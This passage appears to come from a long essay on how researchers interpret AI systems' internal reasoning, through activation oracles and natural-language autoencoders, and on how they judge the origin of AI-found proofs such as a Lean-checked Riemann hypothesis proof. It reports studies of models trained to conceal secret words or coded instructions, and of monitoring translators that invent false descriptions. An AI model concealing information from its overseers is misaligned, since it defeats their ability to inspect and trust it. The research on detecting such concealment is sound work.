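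A model can also use text that has no meaning. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to solve problems by first producing a row of dots, and the transformers did worse without the dots. Lanham and colleagues' model had not benefited from dots, but nobody had trained it to use them.

Other models reason without producing any text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2 to feed its last activations back in as the next input at each reasoning step, instead of choosing a word. It got 34% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possible routes, it got 97% right, compared with 78% in words.

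Hao and colleagues tried to read one of these wordless steps by finding the words closest to it. The maths problem asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The closest words included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3), either of which leads to the right answer, 540. The activations might have contained both results, or only one, with the other appearing because the method was crude.

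### Quine's translator

The philosopher W. V. Quine considered a similar difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any known one, with no interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then says "Gavagai" in different situations and notes when people agree.

People agree to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. But attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are present at exactly the same times, so "gavagai" could refer to any of these without changing when people agree. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

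The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means a rabbit and no if it means a rabbit part. But he first has to translate "is the same as". If the expression he uses means "belongs to the same animal as", people will say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. He can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting his translation of other words.

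Quine concluded that two complete translations of a language could fit everything its speakers would ever be disposed to say, yet conflict with each other, and that there would be no fact about which was right. Noam Chomsky replied that this is only the ordinary problem that evidence never settles a theory, which applies to physics too. On either view, more than one translation can fit all of a speaker's behaviour, so an investigator doesn't have to take a side. Anderson's argument about pictures and propositions has the same form.

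A researcher can change a network's internal states, which Quine's linguist could not do with the people he watched and questioned. If some activations represent a plan to end a line with "rabbit", replacing them with those for "mouse" should produce a line about a mouse. If they represented the colour brown instead, the same replacement would probably have a different effect. The researcher can see the effect in a language she already knows, because the model writes in English.

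Interventions can't distinguish between translations that predict the same effects. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" would give the same poem as replacing "attached rabbit parts" with "attached mouse parts". Most people who study a model wouldn't care about that difference, but they would care whether the model represented "the patient has this disease" or "the doctor suspects this disease". An intervention could help there, because the two should affect later sentences differently.

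### Training a model to translate activations

Recent methods use one language model to describe another's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million questions with known answers, inserting activations into each question at placeholder positions. The question might be whether a text is positive, or what comes just before or after the part that produced the activations.

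The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. Each of 20 versions of a small Google model had been trained to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the conversations, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing the text. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. In another test, models followed coded instructions that they had been trained not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

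This is a sound way to validate a translator, because the experimenters knew the secrets and had kept them out of the text. But an oracle that is right only 21% of the time can sound just as definite when it is wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an answer. The best was to list the possible words beforehand and have the oracle score each one, which also improved its accuracy. This works only if the right word is on the list.

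An oracle can also fail to report a concept that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can cause this failure for a particular concept. The model may therefore have represented a disease even if the oracle does not mention it.

A second method does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, T, turns activations h into a description, and the other, R, turns the description back into activations. Training reduces the average of

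‖h − R(T(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The researchers report this as a score on which 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Before the main training, they taught both copies with summaries of texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

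The researchers tested one description on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete. The first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". They edited the description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. About half the time, the new line ended as they expected from the edit, for example with "a ferocious mouse".

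The result shows that the words in the description correspond to activations that affect the poem. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", since a strong push towards "mouse" might produce a mouse whatever the model had planned. Lindsey and colleagues had already found such a plan in Haiku by a different method, which makes it more credible that the model planned here too.

Another case provides better support because the descriptions led the researchers to a cause they could check without using the translator. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was a native Russian speaker. One question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated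 into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

### How a translator could invent content

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. A reversible code can produce a rival translation, as in Anderson's argument. We could replace T with a translator that applies a code π to its descriptions, and R with one that first applies the reverse code, π⁻¹. The reconstruction would be

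R(π⁻¹(π(T(h)))) = R(T(h)),

so the score would be exactly the same, even if the new descriptions were false in ordinary English. The two copies need only agree with each other. Editing a description could expose such a code, because writing "mouse" in its ordinary sense would no longer produce a mouse.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that something like this can happen in practice. It describes two translators trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One was first trained on reasonable summaries of texts, and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After the main training, their reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, respectively. But when another model compared their descriptions with the original texts, it judged 99.3% of the second translator's claims implausible. The first translator also did poorly,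 with only 7.6% of its claims judged plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Training removed some kinds of false detail. When the researchers had Claude add to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, that sentence soon disappeared from the translator's descriptions because it took up space and didn't help R reconstruct the activations. False details that vary with the text can survive because R can learn to use them as clues.

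The post gives higher figures for the translator that Anthropic trained for Opus 4.6: about 64% of claims about the general theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a dynasty, for which a description might name a king the text never mentions. They advise readers to look for themes and to trust claims more when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Checking claims against the text may slightly underrate the descriptions, because a model can represent something that is not in the text, such as the rhyme it plans to write next.

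*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests a translation by asking a separate model questions about the original text. That model sees the translation but not the activations or the original text. The test shows how much information the translation preserves, and it penalises false details if they lead to wrong answers.

But a translation could pass this test and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that some descriptions may reflect the translator's own processing instead of the studied model's. A translator might recover the question from the activations and then work out for itself how someone would answer it. The tests with secret words rule this out for the words, but they don't show that a translator can report a procedure. Researchers could check that by testing it on a procedure they have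 already traced. Given Haiku's activations for 36 + 59, the translator should describe an estimate of the total and a separate calculation of the last digit. If it describes carrying the 1, the description probably comes from its own knowledge of how addition is usually done.

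## Machine proofs that are correct but whose origin is unclear

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning may doubt both the reasoning and the diagnosis. In mathematics, a computer can remove doubt about the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. By the next day several programs had checked every step, so the proof is correct. But such checks cannot show how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, or whether Claude understood it.

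### What Lean checks

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement and then its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms, its definitions and theorems already proved. For example, to prove that two even numbers have an even sum, the author could call them 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). A reader accepts that step immediately, but the kernel needs the rule that permits it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the older routine, in which mathematicians find a small error in a finished proof, repair it and then find another.

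The kernel cannot check whether the author wrote the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake.

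A true statement that is weaker than the advertised theorem is harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with any does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question from 1960, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but its code proves only a corollary. (OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.)

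The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function has a standard extension to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. That statement is older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

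*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks. Experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The last check mattered because Lean had recently had a bug in its logic. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

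Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If Alpöge and Claude had assumed a difficult step instead of proving it, the assumption would have appeared in the list of axioms.

All these checks would have given the same results if Claude had copied the proof from an unknown manuscript or found it by chance after trying billions of combinations.

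### The main ideas and who had them

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first sets a limit on a weighted count of primes. Let G(x) be a suitable combination of such counts, each measured from its expected value. For any small positive ε, the proof constructs combinations for which

G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

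for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as you like.

The second stage shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push G(x) past its limit. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make G(x) swing up and down by an amount that grows like x^0.6, while the limit with ε = 0.01 is x^0.59. The third stage uses symmetry to rule out zeros with real part less than 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on. Any other zero there would have a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, which the second stage has already ruled out. Mathematicians already understood the second and third stages well, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

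Alpöge describes the first stage as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree d that is zero m times over at each solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. Repeated zeros are found by differentiating, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

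The new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how this came about. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale version, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

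An apt suggestion is some evidence of understanding, but √X appears throughout work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a solver that had only absorbed the literature might guess it. Tens of apt suggestions would be much better evidence, provided that Claude didn't also make thousands of bad ones. Alpöge's account does not settle this, and it is the recollection of a participant who works for Claude's maker. A full record of the conversations would show who proposed each step first and what prompted it. The work also had outside sources, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

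Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. Alpöge's account shows that Claude had expert guidance, but not whether Claude needed it. The only way to test that is to give Claude similar problems without guidance.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador takes the proof as a sign of brute force. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that he automatically generated his analysis, which measures how many fields of mathematics the finished proof draws on. But a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so it can't show how much searching went into it. A proof that draws on many fields could come from a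 blind search or from someone who knew those fields well.

### The shorter version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements were identical and that six kernels accepted the new proof.

A compact account is one mark of understanding, but the shorter version may not show that Claude had come to understand its own proof, because part of the original length was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first described the argument as more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that the figure was about 60,000 and that he had let the proof grow because he finds big numbers funny. He guessed that most of it was unnecessary.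 The original length is therefore poor evidence that Claude was searching without understanding, and some of the shortening may have only removed padding.

Line counts are a crude measure. Sernau's group also released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need explanations that the kernel does not.

In the days after the release, people were still far from fully explaining the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. Lean had already checked the whole argument, so the gaps were in the explanation. Kai Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was too long and rough for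 anyone to say whether it held ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function in which each term has a coefficient that repeats in a fixed pattern. One of them is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

One of these functions helps describe how primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. Success on new cases is usually good evidence of understanding, but extending the proof beyond the zeta function was not really a new test, because the first stage of the argument was built for all these functions at once. The extension does show that the method relies on something the functions share rather than on a peculiarity of the zeta function. Alpöge expects the method to work for the still wider family covered by the extended Riemann hypothesis. If Claude could adapt the proof to that family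 with little help, that would be stronger evidence that it understands the proof.

### Answers that were already in print

Shorter results are easier to trace. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. He deleted the announcement after Bloom replied that it badly misrepresented what had happened. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

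Problem 339, for example, is about which numbers are sums of different members of a given set. Three mathematicians had answered it in 2003, in a paper whose title mentioned a proof of two of Erdős's conjectures. Finding such papers is useful, as Bloom said, but anyone who took the correct answers as evidence of mathematical reasoning would have been wrong about how they were found.

Mathematicians now distinguish more carefully between finding or reproducing a known solution (retrieval), altering a known argument to fit a new case (adaptation), and producing a new argument. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and others keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known predecessor, solutions that turned out to have one, and literature searches.

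To determine a solution's origin, investigators first look for earlier sources. These can be hard to find because the same result may appear under another name, in another language or as a remark in a paper about something else. If they find a source, they compare the steps. Two proofs that share an unusual lemma, an odd choice of constant or a mistake probably have a common origin. Investigators can also check the transcript for a log of web searches, which is good evidence that the model opened a paper. The model's own account of its reasoning may leave out material it memorized in training.

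Problem 281 shows why the comparison is necessary. It starts with an infinite list of numbers. For each one, you choose a remainder and exclude every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by it. The list is such that almost no whole numbers survive, whatever remainders you choose. Erdős asked whether some finite part of the list must already leave as few survivors as you like, again whatever you choose. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, and at first nobody knew of an earlier one. Then a reader of Bloom's site noticed that two old theorems settle the problem in a few lines. One, which Erdős himself published with Harold Davenport in 1936, shows that a finite part is enough if you exclude remainder 0 every time. The other, by C. A. Rogers, shows that excluding 0 every time leaves the most survivors, so a finite part is enough for any other choice too.

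The model's proof took a different route, so the old theorems were apparently not its source, although they made the result much less of an advance. An earlier solution may exist without the solver having used it, and a first search can easily miss one. Suppose that half of the problems listed as open have a solution somewhere in print, and that a careful search finds it 70% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that a solution exists is still

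(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%.

The chance that a search missed an earlier solution falls if many experts have worked on the problem, because one of them would probably have known of it. For an obscure problem neglected for decades, a failed search is much weaker evidence that no solution existed. Even a perfect search of published work would miss anything in the model's training data that came from lecture notes or a forum.

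### A new use for an old formula

Problem 1196 is a better example of a new idea. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in the 1960s that if every member of a primitive set is large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most slightly more than 1. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in these sets, had lowered the proven limit to about 1.4. In April 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved the conjecture.

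The proof uses a function Λ from the nineteenth century. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of a number n is log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero Λ are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. You can therefore treat Λ(q)/log n as the probability of dividing n by q. From 12 you would move to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28.

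A path of such moves goes from each number to one of its divisors, so it can meet a primitive set at most once. If the paths start from enormous numbers in the right proportions, the chance of passing through any large number n is about 1/(n log n). For the members of a primitive set, these events are mutually exclusive, so their chances add up to no more than about 1, which is what the conjecture requires.

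Every ingredient of the proof was well known, but applying this formula to this kind of problem was new. Tao said that the people who had worked on the problem before had all begun with the same standard moves. That is stronger evidence that the argument was new than a failed search of the literature, because Lichtman and others knew the literature closely and would have recognised a borrowed argument. Lichtman also said that the model's original write-up was poor and that it took experts to work out what it was doing. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out the idea, and a person can now follow it in a few minutes.

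### Whether a correct proof is enough

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In their view, a solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. They warn that if companies mass-produce true statements, mathematicians may have no time to digest them or to credit the earlier work behind them.

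Supporters of Lean share some of this concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that doing it hastily would probably cause lasting damage.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. On this view, Alpöge and Claude have not yet produced one. But if mathematicians gradually come to follow the 76,000-line version, it would become a proof at some point without any line changing. It seems clearer to say that it is already a proof that people do not yet understand.

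In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, disputes the declaration. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, is spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it already does with some human proofs.

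A correct proof is enough for someone who only needs the result, but not for someone who hopes to borrow the method. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and they can now rely on those results without reading the proof. People can also gain understanding without a correct proof. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern by taking differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the third round gives 6 and 6, and for nth powers the nth round always gives 1 × 2 × … × n.

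The declaration is about what people understand, and Claude might understand the proof even if no person does. An investigator could test this by asking it what-if questions, such as whether the argument would still hold if the limit on G(x) held only over much shorter ranges of x. The later stages of the proof are already written in Lean with that limit as an explicit assumption, so the investigator could change the assumption and ask Claude to repair the proof or explain why it fails. Lean could check any repair, even one that no person could follow.
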